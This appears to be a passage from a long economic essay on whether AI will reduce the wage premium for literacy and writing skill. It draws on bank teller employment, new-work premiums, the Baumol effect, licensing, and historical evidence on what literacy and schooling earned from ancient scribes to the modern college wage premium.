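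The figures usually quoted for this story don't account for the national increase in tellers. Creators' *What Bank ATMs Teach Us About AI*, an opinion column, cites research by the economist James Bessen that the average urban branch went from about 20 tellers to about 13, while the number of urban branches grew by 43%. At those rates, 100 branches with 2,000 tellers would become 143 branches with about 1,860, a fall of 7%. The number of branches would have had to grow by 54% to keep employment steady. Something else must have contributed to the national increase, perhaps growth outside cities. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) notes that many states were relaxing their limits on new branches in the 1980s and 1990s, so banks might have opened some of the new branches even without ATMs.

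The earlier example of 1,000 grant writers shows more generally when employment rises. Suppose people enter or leave the occupation until its pay returns to the old level. The wage formula then becomes:

new employment ÷ old employment = (output per writer)^(σ − 1)

Here σ still measures how readily customers buy more of the occupation's output when it gets cheaper. If AI doubles each writer's output and σ is 1.57, the value that Althoff and Reichardt use, the city ends up with about 1,480 writers. If σ is 0.5, halving the price raises sales by only 41%, and about 710 writers remain. The number of writers stays the same if σ is 1, because halving the price then exactly doubles sales. These calculations assume that each application still needs a writer. If the model can do the whole job, higher sales won't preserve the occupation.

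Even when demand creates jobs, it doesn't necessarily raise pay. In the calculation with 1,480 writers, the wage is still $40 an hour because newcomers absorb all the extra demand. If nobody could enter, pay for the original 1,000 would rise to about $51. Growing demand therefore supports the premium best in occupations that stay hard to enter, but language models are making many kinds of writing easier to enter. Bank tellers aren't an encouraging example, since their median pay in 2025 was $43,030, compared with $50,980 for all workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*.

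Employers also choose what to do with the time a machine saves. Webb expects a company whose sales staff become five times as productive to keep them all and sell more. A care home under pressure to cut costs might instead employ fewer nurses if each became more productive. He also recalls a study of hotels in the 1980s, in which British managers used computers so that they could hire less skilled staff, while German managers used them to help the same staff provide better service. A technology can lower the return to skill in one firm and preserve it in another. The decline in freelance writing and translation suggests that customers in those markets, at least, have tended to hire fewer people rather than buy more work.

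The number of tellers did eventually fall. The bureau counted 339,200 in 2025, about a third fewer than in 2002, and projects a further decline of 13% by 2035. It attributes the decline partly to fewer customers visiting branches now that they can deposit checks by phone and bank online. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, argues that the phone was the main cause. He calls the cash machine story "only the first half", in a passage quoted by the blog (Roughly) Daily. The cash machine automated one task inside the branch, while the phone removed much of the need for a branch. A language model that helps consultants write reports might similarly increase demand for consultants at first, but that demand could fall once clients start asking the model directly.

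Fear of automation can also raise pay for a time. Webb noted that young doctors may have avoided radiology after years of predictions that AI would replace radiologists. The technology took longer than expected, and he thought this might help explain a shortage of radiologists in 2023. If students now avoid law or journalism and the models turn out less capable than they feared, those who enter anyway could earn more.

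### Extra pay for new work

New technology also creates jobs that nobody did before. These jobs tend to pay more at first because few people know how to do them. NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026) describes two studies of how long the higher pay lasts.

In one of them, Autor and three co-authors identified new work from job titles that first appeared in the US Census Bureau's list of occupations. Between 2011 and 2023, people with new titles earned about 2% more than people of similar backgrounds in the same detailed occupation, industry and county. The premium was just under 5% for titles introduced between 2000 and 2018, but slightly negative for titles from the 1970s. It was about four times larger for work linked to a new technology than for other new work. People with advanced degrees were somewhat more likely to have such jobs than people whose education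 ended with high school.

The other study, by Tarek Hassan, Aakash Kalyani and Pascual Restrepo, followed 6,259 technologies through patents, Wikipedia and 300 million job advertisements. The share of jobs associated with a technology that require a college degree falls from 57% when the technology is new to 34% eighty years later. The researchers argue that graduates are better at learning a technology before it becomes standardised, so the college wage premium depends partly on how many young technologies are in use. They count 25–30 new technologies a year before 1970, nearly 250 a year in the late 1980s and about 100 a year by the mid-2000s. With these numbers, their model produces a 32% increase in the college premium from 1980 to 2010, followed by a plateau.

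Under this theory, the college wage premium could rise again if AI brings another burst of new technologies. That would require graduates to remain better than AI systems at learning unfamiliar tools, and we can't determine from historical data whether they will.

In more recent data, job advertisements that ask for new skills offer higher pay. Koll, Li and Tavares (2026), in *New Skills, Higher Pay?*, define a skill as new if less than 1% of the advertisements that mentioned it between 2010 and 2024 appeared in the first two years. They found 2,046 such skills and compared over 53 million advertisements from 2020 to 2024 that listed pay. Those asking for at least one new skill offered 2–4% more than similar advertisements, and those asking for four or more offered about 10% more. A new job title added nothing to the pay offered unless the job also required new skills.

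The wage premium for AI skills was about 6% in managerial and professional jobs but about 2% in clerical and elementary ones. Skills for building AI tools earned a premium of about 9%, and skills for using them about 4%. This is some of the best evidence that employers pay extra for people who can work with AI. But most of the extra pay goes to technical skills, which a person who reads and writes well might not have.

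These premiums are also small and probably temporary. At two to four per cent, they are below the 9% that the OECD associates with one standard deviation more numeracy. In banking, the jobs that are replacing the teller's paid nearly $70,000 a year when they appeared in the early 2010s but now pay around $52,000, according to Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*. With language models, premiums for new work could fade faster than in the past, because a model can learn a new task once people have written manuals and courses for it. Someone who relied on these premiums would have to keep learning new skills throughout their career.

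### Work that people want a human to do

Some work may keep its value because customers want a person to do it. Webb imagines a household whose monthly grocery bill falls from £400 to £50 after machines take over farming and food processing. It might spend the savings on a therapist, or on restaurant pasta that a chef rolls by hand. Even a perfect machine wouldn't necessarily compete with either if the customer cares who does the work. But not all of the money would reach workers. If every household tried to spend the £350 it saved on a nicer flat, rents would rise and landlords would collect the money.

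In *The Skill Content of AI*, Wong (2026) makes a stronger claim, which doesn't depend on customers preferring people. He argues that AI learns from records, and that no record fully contains first-hand experience. A teacher may notice that a student has given up, and a doctor may know from many earlier conversations how to deliver bad news. A transcript preserves the words but not what the teacher or doctor was responding to. His example is IKEA, where a chatbot came to resolve about 47% of customer inquiries. The company retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior design consultants, and the new service brought in about €1.3 billion. The revenue doesn't show whether the consultants earn more than they did in the call centre.

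In Wong's model, each task combines first-hand skill with knowledge that someone could learn from records. In some tasks that knowledge can replace the skill, so a sufficiently cheap AI eventually takes over. Other tasks require first-hand skill, so AI can't do them at any price. As other work gets cheaper, people spend a larger share of their money on these tasks. If the number of people who can do them grows slowly, their pay rises even though they are no more productive.

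This is the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol, and it has happened before. Wong cites estimates that since 1950 the prices of healthcare, education and personal services have risen 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points a year faster than those of consumer goods. Over 70 years, that makes these services about 1.5 to 2.5 times as expensive relative to goods. But higher prices don't necessarily mean higher wages, since a hospital can charge more without paying its nurses more.

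In this model, pay for ordinary cognitive skill dips while AI takes over routine cognitive work, then recovers because people also need that skill for human-only tasks. First-hand skill comes to pay more in the long run only if human-only tasks depend on it heavily enough, and Wong does not claim to predict how large the gap would be.

He also scored 746 occupations by how much they involve caring for, persuading and coordinating other people. Jobs with similar exposure to language models can score very differently. Nurses, primary school teachers and managers score high, while paralegals, secretaries and bookkeepers score low. If he's right, part of the premium would move to different occupations, and good writers would benefit only if they also worked well with people.

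One reason to doubt that this work will earn a large premium is that AI may not need first-hand experience to imitate what experienced people do. Wong infers that AI can't acquire their skill because the experience behind it is missing from the training data, whereas Autor thinks AI is remarkably good at acquiring tacit knowledge from examples. Companies can also record more consultations and lessons, and let models practise and learn from the results. The limit Wong describes is permanent only if some of the skill never shows up in anything a machine could observe, which he assumes more than he demonstrates.

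The other reason is that a job can need a human and still pay badly. Autor notes that childcare workers are near the bottom of the pay scale because many people can do the job with little formal training. When computers eliminated clerical and factory jobs, many of the people who would have held them competed for cleaning, catering and care work instead, which pushed down wages there. The Baumol effect raises pay only in jobs that newcomers can't easily do, so displaced copywriters and analysts could likewise push down wages in whatever work still needs humans.

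### Licences for lawyers and doctors

Many of the well-paid jobs most exposed to AI are also among the most heavily regulated. Professional bodies for doctors and lawyers set standards and help decide who may practise and, in some cases, how many. Webb told Rodriguez and colleagues that these groups would probably succeed for a long time in slowing changes that threaten their members. He added that they may often have good reason to, since mistakes in medicine and law can do serious harm.

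A licence can therefore keep pay high even if AI makes the underlying skill common. If a model could draft contracts as well as an experienced attorney, a law requiring an attorney to approve each one would preserve some of the attorney's extra pay, but that pay would come from the licence rather than from skill at drafting. Wage data rarely separate the two. The college wage premium could look stable partly because lawyers and doctors have legal protection, even while the return to tested literacy was falling.

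The protection is also limited. Rules about who may sign a document or appear in court don't require a firm to employ junior lawyers for the underlying research. One licensed partner might review a model's output and hire fewer associates. Most copywriters, translators and market researchers don't need a licence, so they would have to rely on demand for their work or on skills that stay scarce.

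## The claim that the premium is a historical exception, and what literacy earned before 1800

A third view is that societies have rarely paid well for reading, writing and analysis, whereas people who forecast that the premium will fall or move to judgment assume that societies normally do. On this view, broad demand for these skills came with the economy that developed after about 1800, and before then literacy was mainly a mark of higher class or office. If this is right, the premium depends on conditions that are fairly recent, though not necessarily fragile, and that language models could end.

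The evidence from before 1800 supports a weaker version of the claim. Few people made a living by reading and writing, and those who could write tended to come from families with money. But skilled work in general already paid well, and clients and employers paid for some kinds of work that required literacy.

### Who makes the claim

The blog essay *Cognitive Skills and Affluence* comes close to claiming in full that the premium is a historical exception. It traces today's high pay for cognitive skill to the Industrial Revolution, which produced far more information for people to measure and act on. But it also cites Venice and the Dutch East India Company as earlier examples of knowledge work, so it doesn't treat 1800 as a sharp dividing line.

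Economists have defended parts of the claim. One theory, associated with Gary Becker, is that parents once had many children and taught them little because skills such as literacy earned so little. When skill began to pay, perhaps during the Industrial Revolution, it became worth investing more in each child. Nick Szabo summarises this theory in the blog post *roundhead revolution* (2006) and argues that data from the economic historian Gregory Clark contradict it. Lawrence Katz, in slides published by the Kansas City Fed, dates rapid growth in the relative demand for educated workers from 1820. That fits the claim's starting date but does not show what literacy earned earlier.

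In a draft chapter, *An Evolutionary Theory of the Industrial Revolution*, Clark accepts that farming made basic work simpler but points out that settled societies also developed specialised trades that paid much more to people with training. Among the Ache, a foraging people in Paraguay, hunters keep improving until their early 40s, long after they are strongest, whereas labourers on a farm in Derby in the 1830s reached their highest pay early in life, which suggests that employers were paying for strength. Taken alone, this comparison could suggest that most men in pre-industrial Europe earned little from skill, but it does not cover the specialised trades.

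The exception claim and Cowen's view that the West has honoured "ideas people" for centuries could both be true, because a society can honour a few philosophers and lawyers while paying very little for ordinary literacy. The two views differ on what AI would end. On the exception view, it is an arrangement only about two hundred years old.

Testing the claim would involve finding out how many people made a living by reading and writing, what they earned, and whether their income came from their skill, their birth or an office they held.

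### How many people could write, and how many lived by it

Most of what historians know about English literacy before 1800 comes from signatures. The Permanent Problem's *The rise and fall of cognitive fitness* (2025) says that under 10% of men could read and write in 1500, which is close to the usual estimate for England. In the early 1640s, when Parliament required men to swear loyalty oaths, about 30% signed their names and the rest made a mark. By the 1750s, when a new law required couples to sign marriage registers, about 60% of grooms and 35–40% of brides could write their names. The government's first national count, published in 1839, gave figures of 60% for men and nearly 50% for women (Vincent, 2009, *The End of Literacy*). Men's signature literacy roughly doubled in the century before industrialisation and then hardly changed for decades.

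A signature is a crude test of literacy. Schools usually taught reading before writing, so many people who made a mark could probably read print. Some people who signed could write nothing but their names, and some brides may have made a mark to avoid embarrassing a groom who couldn't sign. Marriage registers also reflect schooling from about 15 years before the wedding. The sources from before the 1750s are less representative, since poor people seldom left wills and few women signed the oaths.

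Counting individuals can also exaggerate how scarce literacy was, because a family with one reader didn't have to pay a stranger to read its letters. Between 1839 and 1914 an average of 25% of brides and grooms couldn't sign, but Vincent found that in 85% of marriages at least one partner could. If the witnesses are included, only one wedding in 15 had nobody who could sign.

Michael Webb told Rodriguez and colleagues that most people were illiterate a hundred years ago, and that London Underground stations have coloured patterns because most of the first passengers couldn't read. The marriage registers make such widespread illiteracy very unlikely in London. Mass literacy in England is older than Webb suggests, and much of it came before the large office workforces of the twentieth century.

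Far fewer people made a living from their literacy. Gregory King, a herald who estimated the incomes of English families in 1688, counted about 46,000 families in law, the church, government offices and the "liberal arts and sciences", or about 3% of the 1.36 million in his table. He put the average family income at about £140 a year for lawyers, £45 for ordinary clergymen, £40 for artisans and £15 for labourers.

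Historians have since revised many of King's figures, and some of this income was rent rather than pay. Still, the figures suggest that a clergyman, who by then often had a university degree, lived little better than a craftsman. Lawyers had three times as much as either. The difference in pay between lawyers and clergymen probably had more to do with what their clients could afford and who controlled entry to the profession than with how well they read, which can hardly explain it.

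### Scribes, priests and notaries

Literacy has had different economic roles in different societies. In *Writing*, the anthropologist D. K. Jordan (2017) distinguishes "craft literacy", where only specialists can write, as in ancient Egypt and Mesopotamia, from "elite literacy", where upper-class men in general can write, as in classical China or Rome. Specialists can sell their skill because other people lack it. When upper-class men in general can write, writing becomes less useful for earning a living and more useful for showing membership in the upper class.

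Egyptian priests tried to keep writing to themselves. *The Satire of the Trades*, a school text, describes the miseries of potters, washermen and other workers, and presents the scribe as the one man without a boss. Scribes used it to train other scribes, so it is better evidence of what they told their pupils than of what they earned. If the priests succeeded, part of a scribe's reward came from keeping others out, as part of a lawyer's pay today may come from the licence.

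In Mesopotamia, Greece and Rome, being a scribe was an ordinary job, and some scribes were slaves, which is evidence against the idea that literacy marked high status. Low pay is also poor evidence that a skill had little value, because a slave who kept accurate accounts could be very useful to a household, but the owner received the benefit.

Where many members of the elite could write, style became the mark of rank. Elites filled their prose with rare words and allusions to older literature, which took years to learn. In Japan around 1000, Murasaki Shikibu wrote *The Tale of Genji* in a simple syllabic script, because convention kept women from learning the more prestigious script based on Chinese characters. The country's most famous work of literature is therefore in what was then a low-status script, so prestige evidently depended on more than how well someone wrote.

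Medieval English law gave literacy a value that had nothing to do with work. Church courts, which didn't impose the death penalty, claimed the right to try members of the clergy, a privilege known as benefit of clergy. Royal judges came to accept reading as proof that a man was a clergyman, so a layman convicted of a serious crime could escape hanging by reading a verse, usually from Psalm 51, which some men memorised. Parliament limited laymen to one use of the privilege in 1489, dropped the reading test in 1706 and abolished the privilege in 1827.

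Priests also earned a living, but much of their income came with the office. A parish priest received tithes and the produce of church land, and a patron, often a local landowner, chose who got the post. Chaplains without a parish worked for a yearly wage. After the Black Death killed many priests, the survivors asked for more pay, and in 1350 the Archbishop of Canterbury tried to cap it. Custom alone is therefore unlikely to have set priests' wages. They could rise when priests were scarce, although the shortage was of ordained men rather than of people who could read.

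Notaries are a better example of market pay for writing. They drew up contracts, wills and property sales in a form that courts would accept, and charged clients for each document. The chronicler Giovanni Villani counted about 600 notaries in Florence in the late 1330s, when the city had about 90,000 people, or one notary for every 150 residents. Their guild controlled entry to the profession, so their fees reflected limited competition as well as skill.

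Merchants needed people to write letters and keep accounts, and English schools gradually began to prepare pupils for this work. Grammar schools had concentrated on Latin and aimed largely to improve the clergy, though they also trained administrators. *Education and Skills during the First Industrial Revolution in England* (De Pleijt, Koschnick and Wallis, 2026) describes a new kind of school in the seventeenth century. These schools, at first mostly in or near London and for fee-paying pupils, taught double-entry bookkeeping, trigonometry and modern languages. Latin would have been a better way to display a family's rank, so parents who paid for bookkeeping lessons probably expected them to lead to paid work.

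### The Chinese examinations

Imperial China is the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that the premium is a historical exception. For centuries, until 1905, the state chose many of its officials through written examinations on the Confucian classics. Candidates had to know a large body of text and write about it in a demanding literary style. From the Song dynasty onwards, clerks recopied the papers so that examiners couldn't recognise a candidate's handwriting. Men who passed at the higher levels could gain office, wealth and legal privileges. Most men could in principle compete, but a family had to support a son through years of study, which favoured those born into wealthier families.

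Long before 1800, a large state rewarded reading, writing and analysis very generously, and partly on merit. Its examinations rule out the strongest form of the claim, that literacy only displayed status people already had.

They are weaker evidence of a broad market for these skills. The reward came with a government post, and the state decided how many posts there were. If twice as many men had learned to write superb essays, competition would have been fiercer, but the number of magistrates would have stayed the same. The job also didn't depend much on writing essays. According to Jordan, career bureaucrats sometimes hid a district's census records from a new magistrate so that he would need their help to collect taxes. Magistrates relied on these bureaucrats, whose literacy was more ordinary, to do the work.

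The average premium can be small even when a few people earn very large rewards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 men study for the examinations. One becomes a magistrate and earns 20 times an ordinary income, and the other 99 earn an ordinary income. Their average is (99 × 1 + 1 × 20) ÷ 100 = 1.19, or 19% more than if none of them had studied, before subtracting the cost of their years of study. Many unsuccessful candidates did earn something from their education, by working as tutors or private secretaries. Their pay is a closer equivalent to the modern premium than the magistrate's income is.

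### Scribes after the printing press

Printing is the best-known earlier case of a machine taking over work with text. Scribes kept some work in the early years because, as Tabarrok notes in *practicing my handwriting in 1439*, printers struggled with illustrations and complicated layouts. They often left blank spaces for someone to paint in the large initials by hand. As printing improved, they needed less of this help.

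The press had a large advantage only where people wanted many copies of the same text. Letters, contracts, accounts and court records usually existed in one or a few copies, so clerks kept writing them by hand for another four centuries. One reader replied to Tabarrok that legible handwriting seemed useful until at least this century. Practising handwriting in 1439 might have been worthwhile for a young man who meant to become a merchant's clerk, but not for one who planned to copy books.

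Tabarrok also reports that Cowen considers the printing press one of the better analogies for AI, and that the press made people who produce ideas better off in the long run. But in terms of Autor and Thompson's model, the press automated only copying and left the more expert task of composition to people. Language models do both, so authors' gains after Gutenberg are weak evidence that writers will benefit this time.

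### The fall in the skill premium after the Black Death

Historians know much more about builders' pay than about clerks', because churches, colleges and towns kept detailed building accounts for centuries. They use these accounts to calculate a skill premium, the percentage by which a craftsman's wage exceeded an unskilled worker's. In Western Europe it averaged 128% before the Black Death arrived in the late 1340s, and 55% from the early fifteenth to the late nineteenth century. Jensen and Luo (2024), in *The plague, the skill-premium, and the road to modern economic growth*, take these figures from the economic historian Jan Luiten van Zanden. If a labourer earned 4 pence a day, a craftsman would have earned about 9 pence before the plague and about 6 pence afterwards.

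These figures compare craftsmen such as masons and carpenters with labourers, so they don't measure what literacy earned. A mason trained for years but could do most of the job without reading. The series does show that employers paid much more for skill long before 1800, so the theory that parents neglected education because skill earned nothing can't be right as it stands. Clark reports that skilled building workers in English towns earned about twice as much as farm labourers after 1350. His gap is larger than 55%, probably because farm work paid less than labouring on a building site.

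Wages on individual building sites also followed skill closely. In *Skills and human capital in eighteenth-century Spain*, García-Zúñiga and López Losa (2021) studied about 375,000 wage records from the construction of the Royal Palace in Madrid between 1737 and 1805 and found that each wage rate corresponded to a level of skill.

The usual explanation for the premium's fall after the plague starts with interest rates, which dropped by about half across Europe. An apprenticeship cost money at the start and paid off over many years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one cost £20. If a family could earn 10% by lending that money, the training had to raise a son's pay by about £2 a year to be worth it. At 5%, a raise of about £1 a year was enough. More families trained their sons, and the larger supply of craftsmen pushed the premium down.

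Jensen and Luo add that guilds made this effect larger. Because guilds fixed the length of an apprenticeship, cheaper training led more people to train instead of leading each apprentice to train for longer. In the part of their model that covers work outside farming, the relation between pay and numbers is:

skilled wage ÷ unskilled wage = constant × (unskilled workers ÷ skilled workers)

This is the supply-and-demand equation with an elasticity of substitution of 1. When the premium falls from 128% to 55%, the ratio of skilled to unskilled wages falls from 2.28 to 1.55, about a third. The number of unskilled workers per skilled worker must fall by the same proportion, for example from three to two.

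Jensen and Luo were puzzled that the premium stayed low after the population had recovered, which in England happened by the early 1600s. They argue that skilled workers had by then begun to train beyond the guild minimum. As a result, changes in the cost of training affected how much each person learned more than how many people entered the trade, and the premium stayed about the same. This explanation fits the English data, but others might too, since there is only one large fall and one long period of stability to explain.

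Clark writes that the English premium stayed at "this level for 500 years till about 1900", so craftsmen's relative pay didn't jump when England industrialized. The series also shows that a premium can fall by more than half without any new machine, when training becomes easier to get, and still be worth having for centuries.

### What literacy earned in the eighteenth century

The most direct test of the claim comes from Castile in Spain. Álvarez and Ramos-Palencia (2018), in *Human capital and earnings in eighteenth-century Castile*, used a survey of households from about 1750 and found that men with better literacy, numeracy or occupational skills earned more on average, even among men with similar households, jobs and places of residence. These men were also more likely to have a second source of earnings. The earnings gaps were wider in towns than in the countryside, and much wider among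 high earners than among low earners.

However, further tests suggested that most of the link between literacy and pay came from things the survey didn't record, such as ability or family background. If family background was the main cause, that would support the view that literacy was a status marker. If it was ability, employers may have taken literacy as a sign of it, or able men may simply have been more likely to learn to read. The data can't separate these explanations.

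Modern estimates of the wage premium for reading have much the same problem. In this respect, Castile in 1750 looks like the present, whereas the claim that the premium is a historical exception implies that pay worked very differently before 1800.

The evidence that literacy went with wealth is stronger. Clark studied early seventeenth-century wills of men in Suffolk. Among men with similar occupations and places of residence, those who left at least £500 were 45 percentage points more likely to be literate than those who left under £50. By his figures, £500 was about 28 years' wages for a carpenter. Literate men may have earned more and saved it, but rich parents could also more easily pay for a school. Property produced about half of all income in England at the time, so a man could be rich and literate without having earned much from work.

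Landowners may also have influenced who learned to read. Pérez-Artés and Baten (2021) found that people in late seventeenth- and eighteenth-century Spain acquired fewer basic skills where land ownership was more unequal. They argue that people acquired more of these skills in places with many family farms than in places where day labourers worked on large estates. On this account, literacy followed rank partly because powerful people had little interest in teaching the poor.

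People also learned to read for reasons unrelated to pay. A Swedish church law of 1686 required the clergy to test whether families could read the Bible. Many English charity schools opened from the 1680s onwards because their founders wanted to strengthen the Church of England and keep the poor obedient. The number of endowed primary schools in England rose from 314 in 1675 to 1,352 in 1750, but the spread of schools is poor evidence by itself that employers wanted literate workers.

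De Pleijt and colleagues tested whether these schools helped pupils get better work. They combined records of about 3,000 school foundations with records of more than 350,000 apprenticeships that began between 1711 and 1805, then compared parishes that received schools or educational funds at different times. About 60% of the schools and funds came from wills, so their timing depended largely on when a donor died. That makes it less likely that a school arrived because local trade was already growing.

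After a school opened, the number of local apprentices in trades that required reading, writing and mathematics rose by about 10%, while the number in other trades didn't change. Pupils seem to have used what they learned to enter occupations such as engineering and machine building, where apprentices might have to follow written instructions or make calculations. This is the best evidence that literacy had practical value in the English labour market before 1800, well beyond priests and lawyers. But the records don't include wages, so they don't show how much more these pupils went on to earn. The trades also required mathematics and manual skill, so reading alone might not have been enough to enter them.

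These pupils were a minority of workers, and early factories mostly needed people with less education. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda) finds that low wages and a supply of mechanical skills predict well which of England's 41 counties saw their textile industry grow between the 1760s and the 1830s, but literacy doesn't. If literacy began to pay much better after 1800, the first textile mills probably weren't the reason.

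## What literacy and schooling earned from 1800 to 2022

Most of the evidence from England, the first country to industrialise, suggests that pay for literacy did not rise as factories spread, as it should have if the premium came with the industrial economy. In *Human Capital Formation from Occupations*, de Pleijt and Weisdorf (2015) graded by skill the jobs of more than 30,000 men listed in the registers of 26 parishes between 1550 and 1850. The share of unskilled men rose from about 20% in the late sixteenth century to 39% by the early nineteenth.

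Manual workers accounted for nearly all of this deskilling. The share of weavers, tanners and smiths shrank as production moved from workshops to factories, and larger farms replaced smallholders with hired hands. The mix of skills among white-collar workers hardly changed. Most of the growth in unskilled work came after 1700, and it began well before the first cotton mills.

Changes in record-keeping could have produced some of this trend. Clergy recorded an occupation for only 13% of men in the first half-century and 69% in the last. If they began by recording the occupations of the most respectable men, the workforce would seem to lose skill even if nothing had changed. But the trend remains when de Pleijt and Weisdorf use only years in which at least 95% of the men have a recorded occupation, and it agrees with national estimates going back to 1688.

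The new mills also had little need for workers who could read. Harvey Graff, in *Literacy, Jobs, and Industrialization*, draws on the historians Roger Schofield and Michael Sanderson, who found that many of the new industrial jobs went mainly to people who couldn't read or write. Literacy stagnated or fell in industrial towns, partly because children who could earn wages were less likely to go to school. Mill owners most wanted workers who would arrive on time and keep pace with the machines. They sometimes valued trained craftsmen less than other workers, because craftsmen were used to setting their own hours.

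### What employers paid workers who could sign

In 1842 Horace Mann, the secretary of the Massachusetts board of education, asked a selected group of manufacturers whether educated workers were more productive. Two of them estimated the pay gap between workers who signed their names and workers who made a mark, one at about 27% and the other at 18.5%.

Mann, who was campaigning for public schools, claimed a wage gap of 50% between literate and illiterate workers. According to Graff, he apparently averaged two figures, 66% and 40%, which compared each firm's best-paid literate workers with its worst-paid illiterate ones. The two firms' ordinary gaps average 23%, and the historian Maris Vinovskis considers a gap of 10–20% more likely. Even some of this smaller gap may have had little to do with reading, since the manufacturers praised educated workers for being punctual, following directions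 and staying reasonable during labour disputes.

The Hawkesbury Lumber Company in Ontario left much better records. It employed 795 men under contracts made between 1887 and 1903, and its ledgers show each man's job, his monthly pay and whether he signed or made a mark. About 52% could sign. The ledgers give these figures for the 752 men whose pay is known:

| Monthly pay | Men | Share who could sign |
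|---|---|---|
| $10 or less | 12 | 25% |
| $11–20 | 298 | 43% |
| $21–30 | 341 | 49% |
| $31–40 | 48 | 90% |
| $41–50 | 40 | 73% |
| More than $50 | 13 | 77% |

Graff reports that 92% of the men who couldn't sign earned $30 a month or less, compared with 70% of those who could. (The table implies 95% and 78%, so one set must contain an error, but the pattern is the same.) He concludes that illiteracy put these men at only a slight disadvantage in pay.

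The average gap was larger than that suggests. If the men in each pay band earned about its midpoint, those who could sign averaged roughly $26 a month and the others $22, a difference of nearly 20%. Most of that difference comes from the 101 men who earned more than $30, about four in five of whom could sign. Among everyone else the gap was only about 4%. Literacy seems to have helped a few men into the best jobs but made little difference to what a teamster or a millhand earned.

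Even the 20% may overstate what literacy was worth. The ledgers don't record age. Most of the workers were French Canadians, from communities where fewer people could write, and English-speaking men may have had an advantage in promotion for reasons other than literacy. Of the 96 men with more than one contract, 64% of those who couldn't sign their names moved to a higher rate, as did 63% of those who could.

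In Ontario's cities, literacy was too common to earn much. More than 90% of adults there could read and write in the 1860s. Three-quarters of the labourers in Hamilton could too, but they still worked as labourers. At Hawkesbury literacy was scarce, but most of the work didn't require it.

Research on Victorian England also suggests that literacy raised earnings mainly by helping people get better jobs. The economic historian David Mitch found in marriage registers that labourers' sons who could sign their names were more likely to move into a better occupation than their fathers'. Jason Long traced boys from the 1851 census to the 1881 census and found that those who had been in school held better jobs as adults, but the advantage was modest and a father's position mattered more.

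These studies show that literate workers earned somewhat more than illiterate workers in the nineteenth century. They can't show whether the gap had grown since 1800, because nobody has comparable earlier pay records for the same places.

### Schooling and invention

Education may have mattered more to the people who designed and built the machines. De Pleijt and Weisdorf cite research linking French industrialisation to a small, very knowledgeable elite. De Pleijt and colleagues found that new schools in England led more boys into trades requiring reading and mathematics. They also found that places that gained a school teaching practical subjects had about 10% more patenting after 40 years and about 30% more after 60. Patents were rare, so these percentages represent few additional patents.

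One argument is that industrialisation needed highly skilled people to build and maintain machinery and unskilled people to operate it. If so, education could be important to growth even as most manual work came to require less skill. An economy can depend heavily on a few thousand educated mechanics and inventors while the average worker earns almost nothing extra for being able to read.

### Clerks and the high-school premium

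Offices created the first large market for people who read and wrote all day. Railways, banks, insurers and big manufacturers needed staff to write letters, keep accounts and file records. In the United States, clerical workers grew from about 3% of the workforce in 1900 to about 12% in 1950, according to census figures.

Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, tracks the pay gap between clerks and production workers from 1825 to 1959. For the first fifty years he uses the wages of civilians hired by the American military. Clerks' relative pay rose through the nineteenth century and into the early twentieth. Since clerks usually had more schooling, Katz takes this as evidence of a rising high-school premium, the extra pay earned by people who had attended high school.

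His explanation is that factories and other large businesses, powered by water, steam and eventually electricity, wanted more educated workers, but few young Americans could go to high school before about 1910. This is compatible with deskilling on the factory floor, because a firm that replaces craftsmen with machine operators may also need more clerks and managers. Deskilling could even explain part of the widening gap, because if production jobs were getting easier, clerks' pay would have risen relative to production workers' even if the value of clerks' skills hadn't changed.

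From around 1910, towns across the United States opened public high schools, and within two generations finishing high school had become normal. Americans born in 1876 averaged 7.3 years of schooling by age 30, and those born in 1951 averaged 13.2. As schooling spread, both the wage premium for finishing high school and the pay advantage of white-collar workers fell sharply between 1910 and 1960.

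This is probably the closest precedent for what Cowen predicts. People with ordinary reading, writing and arithmetic skills lost much of their pay advantage over manual workers within a lifetime. But the main cause was the spread of education, which increased the relative supply of educated workers faster than relative demand for them grew. Typewriters and adding machines spread in the same decades and may have contributed by making some office work easier to learn.

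A growing supply of one kind of worker can also change what people invent. In a passage quoted in Lumen Learning's *Technology and the Wage Gap*, the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that technology replaced skill in early industrial England because migration had filled the cities with unskilled workers, making it profitable to develop machines they could use. In the twentieth century the number of skilled workers grew rapidly, so inventing tools for them became more profitable. If he's right, the spread of schooling lowered the wage premium at first and later helped to raise it again.

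That would help explain why demand for educated workers grew for so long. Goldin and Katz write in *Long Run Changes in US Wage Structure* that new technology has favoured educated workers for at least a century, so the computer continued an old trend.

### The rise and flattening of the college wage premium

According to Katz, the college wage premium fell between 1914 and 1950, recovered in the 1950s and 1960s, and dipped in the 1970s when many new graduates entered the labour market. It then rose steeply. According to McKay's *What happened to the college wage premium?* (Minneapolis Fed, 2025), graduates earned about 39% more than people with only a high-school diploma in 1980 and 79% more in 2000.

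These percentages come from *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium* (Bengali, Valletta and Zhao, 2025), which compares the weekly pay of full-time workers aged 25 to 64. Graduates' pay rose during the 1980s and 1990s, but that explains only part of the growth in the premium. Among men whose education ended with high school, pay after inflation has mostly fallen since 1980. Women's pay rose in both groups, and until about 2000 it rose faster for graduates. So the doubling of the premium doesn't mean that employers came to value a graduate's skills twice as much.

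Katz attributes much of the rise to slower growth in schooling. Average schooling grew by nearly 0.8 years per decade for people born between 1876 and 1951, but by only 0.27 years per decade for those born between 1951 and 1993. Meanwhile, computers kept raising the demand for graduates, especially in the 1980s and 1990s.

Economists agree that the premium then stopped growing but disagree about when. In Bengali and colleagues' data, it has ranged from about 67% to 80% since 2000 and was 75% in 2023. Katz finds that it rose until 2015. These findings may differ because Bengali and colleagues leave out people with postgraduate degrees. If pay for lawyers, doctors and others with advanced degrees kept growing faster than other workers' pay, a measure that included them would have risen for longer.

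Supply alone can't explain the flattening, which makes it harder to account for than the fall after 1910. The number of graduates was also growing in the 1980s, when the premium was rising, and it put about as much downward pressure on the premium then as in the 2010s. Bengali and colleagues attribute the flattening mainly to demand. They estimate that technology favoured graduates less than before, and that employers found it easier to hire people without degrees instead.

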